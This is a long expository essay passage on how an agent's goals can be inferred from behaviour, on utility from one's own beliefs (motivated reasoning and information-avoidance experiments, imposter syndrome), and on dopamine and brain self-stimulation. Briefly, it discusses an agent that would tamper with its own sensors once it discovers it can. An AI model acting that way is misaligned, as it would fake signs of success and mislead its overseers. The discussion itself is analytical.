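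In another experiment, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 percent of people would accept an experience machine, but 53 percent would take a pill that gave them pleasant feelings without changing their perception of the world. People thus seem reluctant to enter the machine partly because they would lose touch with the world, although a pill is also a more familiar way to change one's mood.

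### Why behaviour rarely settles the question

Surveys are an imperfect guide to what people would do. But Xu and Hubinger argue that even a full record of someone's behaviour would usually fit several kinds of goal. They distinguish goals about external states, internal states, observations and actions.

Their example is Alice, who cares about the outside world. She refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality, doesn't take drugs to feel good, and would die for someone she loves. Suppose we want to describe her as caring only about her internal states. If an ordinary day is worth 5 to her and a day of drugged bliss is worth 9, she ought to take the drug. We can fix this by adding a penalty of 100 to the internal state of having decided to take drugs. The drugged day is then worth −91, so she refuses. A goal about her observations also fits if we give a very low value to seeing herself enter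 the simulation. To explain why she would die for someone she loves, we can give an enormous value to the act of saving a loved one she believes is in danger.

The trick works because we can describe any agent by a list of what it would do in each internal state after each observation. Given some assumptions, which Xu and Hubinger admit they can't state exactly, we can construct many kinds of utility functions that produce the same list. The hedonist in the LessWrong exchange did this by assuming a pain wherever someone who cared about the sister would refuse. So refusing drugs or chatbots can't prove that a goal is about the world, and the hedonist's success in explaining every refusal is no evidence for hedonism.

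Xu and Hubinger propose choosing the simpler of such descriptions, and they compare the problem to one in computer science. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states that reads symbols one at a time. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads to exactly one next state, while a nondeterministic one can have several possible next states. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent, but it may need exponentially more states, up to 1,024 for an original with 10. We can reasonably call a machine nondeterministic if that description is much shorter. Likewise, Alice counts as having an external-state goal because that one assumption explains all her refusals, whereas the internal description needs separate penalties for drugs, hypnosis, and so on.

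This test is sensible, but it doesn't prove anything about how Alice works inside, because an agent could really contain the clumsy list of penalties. Xu and Hubinger also don't have a precise measure of simplicity, and sometimes the test gives no single answer. For instance, it can't distinguish between an observation goal and an internal-state goal for the thermostat. It does count against an external-state goal such as a certain room temperature, because the device responds only to the temperature in a tiny region around its sensor.

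The two kinds of goal can also look the same when an agent doesn't know that it can fool its own sensors. An agent that wants certain observations will then act just like one that cares about the world, until it discovers that it can tamper with what it sees.

### When repeated states rule out a kind of goal

Behaviour can sometimes rule out a kind of goal. Suppose a world consists of a single switch, which an agent can flip or leave alone. An agent that flips it at every step can't have a pure external-state goal, because an agent that preferred the switch on or off would stop once it was in the preferred position.

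The same reasoning applies to internal states. Suppose an agent keeps cycling through the same moods, even though it could stay in any of them. If it cared only about its mood, it would stop at the best one. A repeated cycle of internal states and actions together rules out goals about internal states, goals about actions, and goals about the combination. An agent that ever performs two different actions can't have a goal about actions alone, provided the same actions were available both times.

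These conclusions assume that the agent chooses optimally and that no two of the relevant states are exactly equal in value. A reader of Xu and Hubinger's article pointed out that an agent with a utility of zero for everything could flip the switch forever without making a mistake. Xu and Hubinger replied that the argument works if every possible history has a different utility. They think this is plausible when a complicated utility function applies to a small set of possibilities, but they don't know how realistic it is in general.

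The agent's values must also stay the same over time. If it wanted the switch on at odd steps and off at even ones, it would do best to flip the switch at every step. The cycle must return the agent to the same internal state, which makes the test hard to apply to people. A woman who is cheerful on Monday, gloomy on Tuesday and cheerful again on Wednesday has not returned to Monday's internal state, because she now remembers Tuesday.

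### Choices that reveal a taste for beliefs

Economists have a related problem with people who care directly about what they believe. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.5 that his colleagues admire him, and he can choose among several tests of whether they do. His utility might be 10*q* if he enjoys believing it, or −10*q* if he hates believing it, where *q* is his later credence. As long as he updates correctly, his expected later credence is 0.5 whichever test he takes, so his expected utility is 5 in the first case and −5 in the second. Either way, he is indifferent between all the tests, and between testing and not testing, so an economist can't tell from his choices of information whether he enjoys the belief or hates it.

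Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, gets round this by considering people who distort their beliefs and expect to do so. His method uses choices between "contingent menus", which fix, for each possible state of the world, the chances of receiving various sets of later options. After picking a contingent menu, the person receives one of the sets. She learns something about the world by seeing which set she received, and then chooses an option from it.

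For example, an investor may be deciding whether to open her banking app. If she doesn't, she learns nothing and can't act. If she does, she learns something about the market from the prices and her balance, which also determine which investments she can make. Suppose she learns that the market isn't bad, but not whether it is good or merely normal. She likes to believe that it is good, so she will be tempted to treat the news as proof of that and invest too much. In Salonia's model, she can't do the same with conclusive bad news, because she can't distort her beliefs to include a possibility that the evidence has ruled out.

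We need two kinds of choice to find out what she values. In the first kind, each piece of news is followed by only one option, so she can't act on a distorted belief, and her choices show how she values outcomes and news when she updates correctly. In the second kind, the news stays the same but the set of options varies. If she prefers having only a cautious investment available to having both it and a bold one, she expects the bold one to tempt her.

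Salonia's formula for the value of a set of options *M*, after a given piece of news, is in simplified notation

max over *f* in *M* of [*B*(*f*) + α*D*(*f*)] − α × max over *g* in *M* of *D*(*g*)

Here *B* is the expected utility of an option if she updates correctly, *D* is its expected utility on her preferred reading of the news, and α is the strength of the temptation. Suppose the cautious investment has *B* = 6 and *D* = 6, the bold one has *B* = 4 and *D* = 10, and α is 0.25. If only the cautious investment is available, it is worth 6. If both are available, the cautious one is worth 6 − 0.25 × (10 − 6) = 5, because resisting the bold one is unpleasant, and the bold one is worth 4. She still picks the cautious investment, but she would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to have the bold one removed. Dividing that 1 unit by the difference of 4 in *D* gives α. If α were 1, the cautious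 investment would be worth only 2 when both were available, so she would take the bold one.

She could dislike extra options for reasons unrelated to belief, such as a weakness for gambling. Salonia addresses this with an axiom that adding tempting alternatives must not make her worse off if the same option is best on both a correct update and the preferred reading. An investor who still paid to remove options in that case would not fit the model. Salonia proves that a person's choices satisfy this and seven other axioms if and only if his formula describes them. The choices then determine her original and distorted credences, her tastes for outcomes and beliefs (apart from the scale's zero and unit), and α wherever the news differs from what she most wanted to hear.

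Salonia also sketches an experiment in which one person, the dictator, divides 10 units of money between herself and a recipient, but only an uncertain fraction of what she gives will arrive. She enjoys believing that her gift does a lot of good. With his utility function, she gives 5 units if she expects a fifth of the gift to arrive, and 8 if she expects half. If she updated correctly, she would always want to learn the fraction. If she expects to talk herself into the highest possible figure and give too much, she may prefer not to know. The experimenter can offer her the information together with a chance to fix in advance how much she will give for each thing she might learn. If she accepts this offer but turns down the information on its own, she wants to know the fraction but doesn't trust herself to give the right amount once she knows it.

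This does not overturn Xu and Hubinger's argument. They let a utility function give any value to any internal state, while Salonia's axioms exclude most such functions, and he observes choices about future options that an ordinary record of behaviour would not contain. His method also depends on self-knowledge, because an investor who distorts her beliefs without expecting to would see no reason to pay an adviser to keep her from acting on them. And if she enjoyed certain beliefs but always updated correctly, her choices could not show which beliefs she enjoyed, as with the man with the admiring colleagues.

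## Wanting to feel important: utility that depends on one's own beliefs

A man who says that he wants to feel important could have one of three goals. He might want to be important, to believe that he is, or to have the warm feeling that this belief usually produces. If being important means to him that his department would struggle without him, then the first is an external-state goal, because its fulfilment depends on the department. The other two are internal-state goals, but one is about a credence and the other about a feeling, and he can have either without the other. He may be certain that his colleagues need him but be too depressed to feel any warmth about it, or a few drinks may give him the feeling without changing his beliefs.

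Usually the man does useful work, notices that people rely on him, concludes that he is important, and feels good about it. He can get the feeling by acting on any part of this chain. He can change the world, for example by learning to do a job that nobody else can do. He can change his belief, for example by rereading thank-you cards and throwing complaints away. Or he can change how readily the belief produces the feeling, by using a drug or training himself to take more pleasure in what he already believes.

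| What he changes | Being important | Believing that he is | Feeling important |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | Helps | Helps if he finds out | Helps if he finds out |
| His belief | No help | Helps | Helps |
| How readily belief produces the feeling | No help | No help | Helps |

Suppose the strength of the feeling is *k* × *p*, where *p* is his credence that he is important and *k* is how strongly he responds to it. If *k* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, becoming certain that he is important would double the strength from 0.5 to 1, and so would raising *k* to 2. If he only wants the feeling, he has no reason to prefer a false belief to a stronger response, and he should choose whichever has fewer drawbacks. Raising *k* has the advantage of letting him keep an accurate belief to make decisions with. But if he wants the belief itself, a pill that produced only the feeling would be useless to him.

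### Utility from a belief

Belief-dependent utility, written *u*(*p*), is the utility an agent gets directly from having credence *p*, apart from any decision the credence guides. In the simplest version, the agent's total utility is *v*(*a*, *s*) + *u*(*p*), where *v* covers everything else the agent cares about and depends on the act *a* and the state of the world *s*. *u* rises with *p* for the man who wants to believe that he is important, and is constant for the gardener.

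The simplest case, *u*(*p*) = *p*, is closely related to perceived utility. Suppose a woman wants to be important, and assigns utility 1 to being important and 0 to anything else. If her credence that she is important is *p*, then her perceived utility is also *p*. An agent meant to become important, but mistakenly built to maximise perceived utility, would therefore behave just like a man with *u*(*p*) = *p*, although the man is making no mistake, because he wants the belief itself.

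*Thoughts and Players* (2022) explains that mainstream economics has treated beliefs only as inputs to decisions. In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens argued that some beliefs are more desirable to hold than accurate ones, and two years later Thomas Schelling published the essay "The Mind as a Consuming Organ". In *Mindful Economics* (2016), Bénabou and Tirole develop Schelling's idea by treating beliefs as goods that people consume, invest in and produce. People produce beliefs from information, and can make them more pleasant by avoiding, misreading or forgetting some of it.

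Bénabou and Tirole modelled self-confidence in 2002, and Botond Kőszegi's article on "ego utility" followed in 2006. Ego utility is the utility someone gets from thinking well of herself, and Kőszegi used it to explain why people choose tasks that protect their self-esteem. A difficult task is partly a test of ability, so someone may turn down a job she would probably do well, because failing would lower her opinion of herself.

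Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, combine these ideas in one framework. A person has a fixed trait, such as ability or generosity, but doesn't know exactly how much of it she has. Her self-image is the probability she gives to each possible amount, and her utility rises as she shifts probability towards higher amounts. The man's *p* is the simplest case, with only two possibilities. For pure self-esteem, they write utility as *s* × *f*(self-image), where *s* measures how salient her self-image is to her. A change in *s* changes how much utility she gets from the same belief, much as a change in *k* does for the man.

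They list other reasons to want a good opinion of oneself. It can make the future look brighter, help a weak-willed person persevere, and make her more convincing to others. In the last two cases, the belief is useful for what it leads to, like the house seller's false belief about her debt. Self-esteem is harder to distinguish from pleasure at one's prospects, since able people can usually expect better futures. But Bénabou and Henkel point out that people close to death, who have little future to look forward to, still want to keep their dignity and think well of themselves.

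### Whether to take a decisive test

Suppose the man's credence that he is important is 0.5, and he can take a free test that would settle the question. None of his decisions depend on the answer. If he declines, he keeps *u*(0.5). If he takes the test, he is equally likely to get *u*(1) or *u*(0). The table gives his expected utility for three versions of *u*. It also includes a less reliable test, which gives the right answer three times out of four and so moves his credence to 0.75 or 0.25.

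| Utility of credence *p* | Decline | Take the less reliable test | Take the decisive test | Become certain without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*p* | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 1 |
| *p* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| *p*² | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1 |

With √*p*, which is concave (it rises more and more slowly), he should decline the test, because good news would raise his utility by 0.29, bad news would lower it by 0.71, and the two are equally likely. With *p*², which is convex, good news would raise his utility by 0.75 and bad news would lower it by only 0.25, so he should take the test. With *u* = *p*, the gain and the loss are equal, so he is indifferent. Bénabou and Tirole note that we can only learn the shape of people's utility functions by studying people.

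Usually the man would also have some use for the answer. Suppose he is wondering whether to ask for a raise, which would be worth 1 to him if he is important and −1 if he isn't, while not asking is worth 0. Without the test, asking has an expected utility of 0. With it, he would ask only if he turned out to be important, for an expected utility of 0.5. By Good's theorem, such a benefit can't be negative. If *u* = √*p*, the test lowers his expected belief-dependent utility by 0.21, so he should still take it. If the stakes were a fifth as large, the benefit would be only 0.1 and he should decline.

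The last column of the table shows that becoming certain without evidence raises his utility in all three cases. A test can't change his expected credence, which stays at 0.5, so whether he wants one depends on the curvature of *u*. Distorting his belief raises the credence itself, which raises his utility whenever *u* is increasing. Avoiding information and distorting belief are therefore different acts, and someone may have reason to do one but not the other. The man with *u* = *p*² is eager to take the test, yet he also has the most to gain from distorting his belief, since his utility would rise from 0.25 to 1. Someone who declines the test may still have exactly the credence his evidence supports.

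Whether a distortion works also depends on whether he knows about it. Suppose he takes the decisive test, but half the time that he gets a bad result, he later remembers it as good. He will remember a good result with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If he trusts his memory, he will be certain in all those cases that he is important, and his expected credence will be 0.75. If he knows about his habit, remembering a good result will raise his credence only to 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. His expected credence is then 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.5, the same as before the test.

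If someone knows that his memory is biased, it is just a less informative test. It gives him an expected utility of 0.61 with √*p* and 0.33 with *p*², compared with 0.50 in both cases if he remembers accurately. His beliefs can still look conceited. If everyone had this bias and knew it, and half of them were important, three quarters would think they were probably important. Bénabou and Tirole make this point about surveys in which most people rate themselves above average. Such surveys don't prove that anyone is reasoning badly, because Bayesian updating fixes the average of people's credences but not how many of them are above 0.5.

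### Not looking, to protect one's self-image

People do turn down free information when it could damage their self-image. The best-known experiment, which Bénabou and Henkel describe in detail, is about generosity. Dana and colleagues (2007) had participants choose between two payments. Option A gave the chooser $6 and option B gave her $5. In one version of the game, a second person received $1 from A and $5 from B, so the chooser could give up $1 to get the other person $4 more. When people knew they were in this version, 74 percent chose B. In the other version, the second person received $5 from A and $1 from B, so A was better for both.

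Another group knew only that the two versions were equally likely, and could click a button to find out which one they were in. Only 56 percent clicked, and 87 percent of those who didn't click took the $6. Someone who would give up $1 so that the other person got $4 more should click, since clicking is free. But someone who mainly wants to believe she is generous may do better not to click, because she can then take the $6 and tell herself that it may have been the best choice for both of them. The button therefore helps distinguish wanting to be generous from wanting to believe that one is.

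Only 32 people chose whether to click in the original experiment, but the result has held up. Vu and colleagues (2023) combined 22 studies, with 6,531 participants in total, and found that 40 percent avoided the information. Avoidance also depends on price. Serra-Garcia and Szech (2022) offered participants an envelope that was equally likely to be empty or to contain a $10 donation to charity. Participants could open it before deciding whether to donate its contents or take a smaller sum, around $2.50, for themselves. Slightly less than half left it closed when opening it was free. About 30 percent did so when leaving it closed cost 10 cents, and about 70 percent when opening it cost 10 cents. It seems that many of these people wanted a good self-image but would not pay much for it.

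Self-image explains only part of this avoidance. Exley and Kessler (2023) added a condition in which the chooser's payment went to a third person. The chooser could no longer be selfish, so she had no self-image to protect, and someone who avoided the information was probably confused or not paying attention. Fewer people avoided it in this condition, but many still did. Exley and Kessler concluded that self-image accounts for only 19 to 34 percent of the avoidance in the original game.

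### How people respond to news about their ability

Many experiments study people's beliefs about their own intelligence, because most people care about it and a test can measure it quickly. In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) gave participants an IQ test and put them in groups of ten. Each participant estimated how likely she was to hold each rank in her group. Three times, she then learned whether she had scored above or below another member, and restated her beliefs after each comparison. Participants earned more money for more accurate beliefs. After good news, their updates were fairly close to what Bayes' rule requires. After bad news, their updates were much less predictable and depended too little on the strength of the evidence.

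Eil and Rao found a similar pattern for beauty among participants who had rated each other's attractiveness after speed dating. In a control condition, participants received equivalent information about a rank the experimenters had assigned them arbitrarily, and they responded to good and bad news in the same way. This makes it unlikely that people are just worse at calculating with bad news.

At the end, participants could learn their true rank. Those who believed they were near the top were willing to pay for the information, while those who believed they were near the bottom had to be paid to accept it. None of the three utility functions in the table above predicts this, since each favours the same choice at every credence between 0 and 1, but other functions do. Suppose someone can learn only whether she is in the top half, and her utility is ½ + 4(*p* − ½)³, which is nearly flat around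 0.5 and steep near 0 and 1. At *p* = 0.75, her utility is 0.56 and she can expect 0.75 from a decisive test, so she should take it. At *p* = 0.25, her utility is 0.44 and she can expect only 0.25, so she should refuse. She loves being sure that she is clever and dreads being sure that she isn't, but she doesn't much mind how confident she is in between. Another possible explanation is that people who have brushed off bad news suspect that the truth is worse than they have admitted.

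In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022) used a simpler question, whether a participant's IQ score was in the top half. Each participant received four signals and knew that each was correct with probability 0.75. If a participant starts with a credence of 0.5 that she is in the top half, a good signal should triple her odds and a bad one should divide them by three, so one of each should return her to 0.5. Participants generally changed their beliefs too little, but they gave good signals substantially more weight than bad ones. With both biases, for example, a good signal might only double her odds and a bad one only divide them by 1.5. Her odds after one of each would then be 2/1.5 = 1.33, a credence of 0.57, and after two of each her credence would be 0.64, even though the evidence is balanced.

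Both biases were much weaker when participants received the same kind of signals about a robot's performance. Participants who had become more confident because of random errors in the signals were more likely to enter a competition. The effect was about equally strong in more and less biased participants, so the more biased ones apparently didn't correct for their bias when deciding whether to enter.

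Status can have a similar effect even when it has nothing to do with merit. In an experiment that Bénabou and Henkel also review, González-Jiménez (2022) gave some participants high status in their group regardless of their IQ scores. Low-ability participants given high status ended up as confident as high-ability participants and performed as well in a later task. They also looked at the available feedback less often. Much like the man who wants to feel important, they treated a meaningless rank as evidence about themselves and avoided information that might have corrected them.

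### Forgetting bad feedback

People who accept bad news at first can still forget it later. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) studied how feedback affects people's beliefs over time. Positive feedback had a lasting effect. Negative feedback changed beliefs in the short run, but the effect faded, partly because people were worse at recalling it. Paying people for accurate beliefs weakened this pattern. This suggests the forgetting is at least partly motivated, since money shouldn't help people recover a memory they no longer have.

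Bénabou and Tirole describe a memory experiment by Chew and colleagues in which participants answered four questions from an IQ test. Two months later they saw those questions and two new ones, along with the answers, and could earn money by correctly remembering how they had done. They were six times as likely to remember a wrong answer as right than to remember a right answer as wrong. When they saw the new questions, 56 percent falsely remembered having answered correctly, and only 9 percent falsely remembered having answered wrongly.

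These figures are weaker evidence of a motive than they seem. Someone who usually gets such questions right, but can't remember a particular one, may reasonably guess that she got it right. Such guesses would produce the same kind of errors without any wish to feel clever. Chew and colleagues found that people who made one kind of flattering error also tended to make the others, but this could reflect either a single motive or a habit of guessing. Zimmermann's result about incentives is better evidence, because the bias shrank when people had more to gain from the truth.

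### Experiments that do not find the bias

Several experiments have found no such bias, or have found it only in some conditions. Coutts compared how participants updated on news about themselves, news about money they might receive, and news that was neither good nor bad for them, and found no differences. If vanity or hope had distorted their beliefs, they should have updated differently on the neutral news. Barron (2021), in *Belief Updating*, looked only at money. His participants received signals about the contents of an urn that determined how much they would earn, and on average they updated almost as Bayes' rule requires. He found no sizeable minority who gave more weight to good news.

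Barron's result is compatible with ego utility, because the contents of an urn don't reflect on the person who draws from it. Coutts's result is harder to reconcile with it, because some of his news was about the participants themselves. However, they knew they would learn the truth at the end of the experiment, which may have mattered. Someone about to learn her true score has little time to enjoy a flattering belief and may be disappointed when she loses it. Drobner (2022) tested this idea by telling some participants that they would eventually learn how their IQ compared with others' and telling the rest that they would not. The bias in favour of good news was stronger among those who didn't expect to find out. This difference is hard to explain as a mistake in arithmetic, because both groups had the same calculation to do.

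Drobner and Goerg (2024) found that people can also protect themselves by changing their minds about what matters. Participants who did not expect to learn the truth about their intelligence judged intelligence to be more relevant to success at university and at work after good news about their own, and less relevant after bad news. A man who learns that his department can manage without him could similarly decide that the department was never very important. He would still accept the bad news, but it would affect him less. His new opinion of the department may itself be a distorted belief, though, if he has no better reason for it.

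Other results suggest that the bias depends on the person and the task. Buser and colleagues (2018) gave participants three tests and found no significant correlation across tests in how asymmetrically they updated their beliefs, so we can't simply divide people into those who flatter themselves and those who don't. Thaler (2021) found that men gave extra weight to good news about their general knowledge much more than women did.

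Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar (2021), in *A (Dynamic) Investigation of Stereotypes, Belief-Updating, and Behavior*, gave people feedback on their verbal and mathematical skills and brought them back a week later. Before the feedback, men were more optimistic than women about their own performance, especially in mathematics. Much of this gap remained a week later, particularly among people who had received negative feedback. Coffman and colleagues conclude that motivated reasoning does not explain their results well. If people mainly wanted to think well of their own ability, we would expect women to drop a discouraging view of their mathematics more readily than they did.

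The bias is probably real, but much less general than the early experiments suggested. It seems most likely to appear when the news concerns a trait people are proud of and they don't expect to learn the truth. We also can't infer much about the exact shape of *u*(*p*) from these experiments, because a preference for good news only requires *u* to be increasing. Choices about whether to learn the truth reveal more about its curvature, but Exley and Kessler's control condition shows that many people avoid information for reasons unrelated to their self-image.

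### When the motivated belief is unflattering

Some people hold on to a belief that makes them feel worse. In *Imposter Syndrome and Self-Deception*, Gadsby describes Sarah, a doctoral student in philosophy with excellent grades and a supervisor who often praises her. She believes that she is less intelligent than the other students and owes her success mostly to luck, and she fears that people will find out. When she receives comments on her work, she skims the praise and looks for the criticism. She hardly remembers the positive reactions to her talks, but vividly recalls one scornful questioner from months ago. Her attention and memory are selective, like those of the people in the experiments, but hers favor unflattering evidence.

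Gadsby suggests that people like Sarah sometimes deceive themselves because a low opinion of their ability makes them work harder. He thinks this can happen when someone strongly wants to succeed, believes that success takes a lot of effort, believes that effort can make up for a lack of ability, and would gain little from an accurate view of her ability. He argues that the last condition often holds in academic life because nobody can say exactly what leads to a permanent job. Knowing how good she is at various tasks doesn't help someone plan much if she doesn't know which of them she needs to perform. The chances are also poor enough to make effort seem necessary, since one estimate is that only 3.5 percent of doctoral students obtain a permanent university position.

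How ability and effort combine determines which false belief is useful. If results depend on ability multiplied by effort, someone who thinks she has almost no ability will expect almost nothing from working, so she may give up. Gadsby gives the example of not bothering to play chess because one is hopeless at it. In that case, confidence is motivating. But a less confident belief can help if effort adds to ability instead. Say Sarah needs 100 points to pass an exam. Her ability is worth 60 points and each hour of study adds 5, so she needs to study for eight hours, but she always stops after two thirds of the time she thinks she needs. With an accurate belief, she would study for five hours and twenty minutes and fail with about 87 points. If she believed her ability was worth only 40 points, she would think she needed twelve hours, stop after eight, and pass.

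Gadsby counts both the pain of Sarah's belief and its effect on her work as belief-based utility. In the terms used here, only the pain is part of *u*(*p*), and it gives her a reason to think better of herself. Her reason to think worse of herself comes from her goal of succeeding, which is mostly about the world. If passing adds 10 to her utility and the unhappiness subtracts 4, the unflattering belief is worth having, but it wouldn't be if the unhappiness subtracted 11. A strong enough desire for success can therefore make a false belief worthwhile even though *u*(*p*) favours the opposite belief.

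An obvious objection, which Gadsby attributes to Steven Pinker, is that Sarah could simply work harder without deceiving herself. Gadsby replies that people do motivate themselves in this roundabout way. For example, some students deliberately dwell on how unprepared they are so that they will study more. This shows that people use the method, but not that it explains imposter syndrome. Psychologists usually attribute the syndrome to unsupportive or conflict-ridden families, in which people learn to belittle themselves. Gadsby points out that measures of imposter syndrome correlate only weakly with family background but strongly with perfectionism. That fits his theory, but perfectionists might also doubt themselves just because their standards are so high.

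His theory would be easier to test if we looked at what happens when effort stops being useful. If Sarah's low opinion of herself is there to make her work, it should soften once she has a secure job and no further ambitions, whereas an ingrained habit should persist.

If Gadsby is right about someone like Sarah, curing her of the belief could make her less successful. He suggests that she might keep the belief but try to be less upset by it, as the philosopher Amy Olberding has done. Olberding still sometimes feels like a fraud among academics but no longer minds much. Being less upset might also make Sarah work less hard, though, because people like her may be driven partly by the fear of being exposed.

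## Maximising dopamine: inner states that can be reached without belief

The man who wants to believe he is important can't succeed without holding that belief. An agent that wants a high level of dopamine may not need any belief about its success, since a wire or a drug could raise the level directly. Whether a false belief could ever help such an agent depends on what makes dopamine neurons, the nerve cells that release dopamine, more or less active.

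### What dopamine neurons signal

The leading theory is that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors, which are the reward received minus the reward expected. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the theory to a 1997 paper by Schultz, Dayan and Montague, who compared recordings from monkeys with a learning algorithm from computer science. Between 55 and 80 percent of the dopamine neurons in those recordings fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. Their firing did not change after a fully expected reward, and it fell when an expected reward failed to come.

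The algorithm, temporal difference learning, assigns each moment a value, which is the total reward the animal expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The prediction error at time *t* is

δ(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ*V*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*)

Here *r* is the reward, *V* is the value, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 1 and a light comes on shortly before a monkey gets juice worth 1. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once the monkey has learned what the light means, the light produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, because it raises the expected reward from 0 to 1. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if it doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

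Prediction errors seem to drive learning. A rat that already knows that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that accompanies the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. Steinberg and colleagues found that rats did learn about the second cue if their dopamine neurons were artificially activated. So dopamine can cause learning, as the theory predicts.

The theory has needed several revisions. Dopamine neurons that connect to different parts of the brain behave differently, and many do not signal prediction errors. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine in one region rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the original theory predicts no response. A small change to the theory's assumption about how value grows near the goal can account for this rise. Some dopamine neurons also respond when an animal gets a different reward from the one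 it expected, even if the two are about equally valuable. Dudhabhate and Costa consider it harder to explain why dopamine contributes to learning when there is no reward. They discuss proposals that dopamine signals how noticeable an event is, or errors in predicting things other than value.

In another rival theory, ANCCR, animals learn by searching their memory for possible causes when a reward arrives, and dopamine marks events as likely causes. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports evidence for this view. Dopamine responses to a cue emerged after about 25 trials without the reward, but dips in response to the missing reward took about 107. On the standard theory, the two should develop together or the dips should come first, though a version of that theory in which animals learn the timing of rewards later might explain the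 delay. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) found that the ramps depend on the time between trials, and ANCCR explains this more simply too.

Qian and colleagues found opposing evidence by giving animals extra rewards, which weaken the connection between a cue and its reward. The connection weakened more when the extra rewards were unannounced than when they had their own cue, as we would expect if animals learn by predicting. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) disputes this interpretation because animals may treat the two cues as alike, in which case the second cue would help preserve what they learned about the first.

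This dispute matters less to an agent that wants dopamine than to neuroscientists. On all these accounts, what an animal has learned affects how much dopamine it ordinarily releases. But experimenters can also activate dopamine neurons directly, whatever the animal expects.

### Why a dopamine maximiser is not a pleasure maximiser

Neuroscientists distinguish between wanting a reward, which is the motivation to get it, and liking it, which is the pleasure of having it. Popular accounts often overlook this distinction and describe dopamine as a pleasure chemical. Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes how he and his colleagues first found the difference in rats, and how later studies confirmed it in people. When amphetamine or L-DOPA (which the brain converts into dopamine) causes a dopamine surge, the size of the surge is a poor predictor of how much people like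 the drug, but a better predictor of how much more of it they want.

Rats can't report pleasure, so researchers infer it from their facial expressions. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) explains that rats, human infants and other primates make many of the same expressions in response to sweet and bitter tastes. By injecting tiny amounts of drugs into rats' brains, researchers have found "hedonic hotspots" where certain chemicals, including opioids, increase the signs of liking. One hotspot, described in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, has a volume of about 0.8 cubic millimetres. Stimulating opioid receptors there made sugar seem more pleasant to the rats, but stimulating them at the other end of the same brain structure made it seem less pleasant.

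*The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood* (Liggins, Pihl and colleagues, 2012) reports that L-DOPA did not improve the mood of healthy volunteers. In earlier studies it reviews, bromocriptine, which activates dopamine receptors, usually left positive mood unchanged and once lowered it. Stimulants such as amphetamine reliably improve mood, but they also affect other chemicals in the brain. The studies of more selective drugs were small, often with 10 to 40 participants, so they could have missed a modest effect. Dopamine may also make particular events feel better without improving mood in general. In a gambling experiment, a drug that boosted dopamine made people about as happy with small rewards as with larger ones.

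A dopamine maximiser could therefore make choices that a pleasure maximiser would reject. It would take a drug that doubled its dopamine but left it with a constant, joyless craving. It would refuse an injection into a hedonic hotspot that gave it great pleasure but slightly lowered its dopamine. Some people with Parkinson's disease have experienced a milder version of the first outcome. *Subjective feelings associated with expectations and rewards during risky decision-making* (2024) describes impulse control disorder in these patients as a behavioural addiction brought on by drugs that act on the dopamine system.

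### Rats and people with electrodes

The idea of wireheading comes from experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner began in 1953. Olds recalls in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* that he got the idea for the experiments by misreading the title of a talk. He thought the speaker was going to reward animals by stimulating their brains, but the stimulation was unpleasant. Soon afterwards, he put a rat with an electrode in its brain into a large box and switched on the current for half a second whenever it entered one corner. The rat kept returning to the corner and eventually stayed there.

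*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the discovery, and *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) described the method in detail. A rat could give itself a shock of up to half a second by pressing a pedal. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and at most about five times an hour after that. When the shock was rewarding, they pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour, and the rate reached 7,000 an hour with electrodes in the best places. One rat pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate.

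Some of Olds's colleagues suspected that each shock caused something like an itch, which the next shock relieved. He tested this by making rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. An itch would have disappeared overnight, so the rats must have remembered the reward and wanted more of it.

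The rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet to get the brain stimulation, and tolerated four times as much pain as hungry rats did for food. In another experiment, rats could eat for only 45 minutes a day. When given a second pedal that stimulated their brains, they almost stopped eating, and would have starved if the experimenter had not intervened. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) repeats a story about macaques that gripped the stimulation control so tightly that the experimenter could only take it away with a motor normally used to retract an aeroplane's landing gear.

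But the location of the electrode mattered. One rat with an electrode near the front of its brain pressed about 1,000 times an hour when given an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when given the whole day. It seemed to have had enough, as animals do with food. Olds's electrodes affected all the cells within at least half a millimetre, so his results do not show which chemical was responsible. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* provides more direct evidence about dopamine, from mice whose dopamine neurons responded to laser light. The mice quickly learned to press a lever that switched the laser on, and they showed no sign of becoming satisfied.

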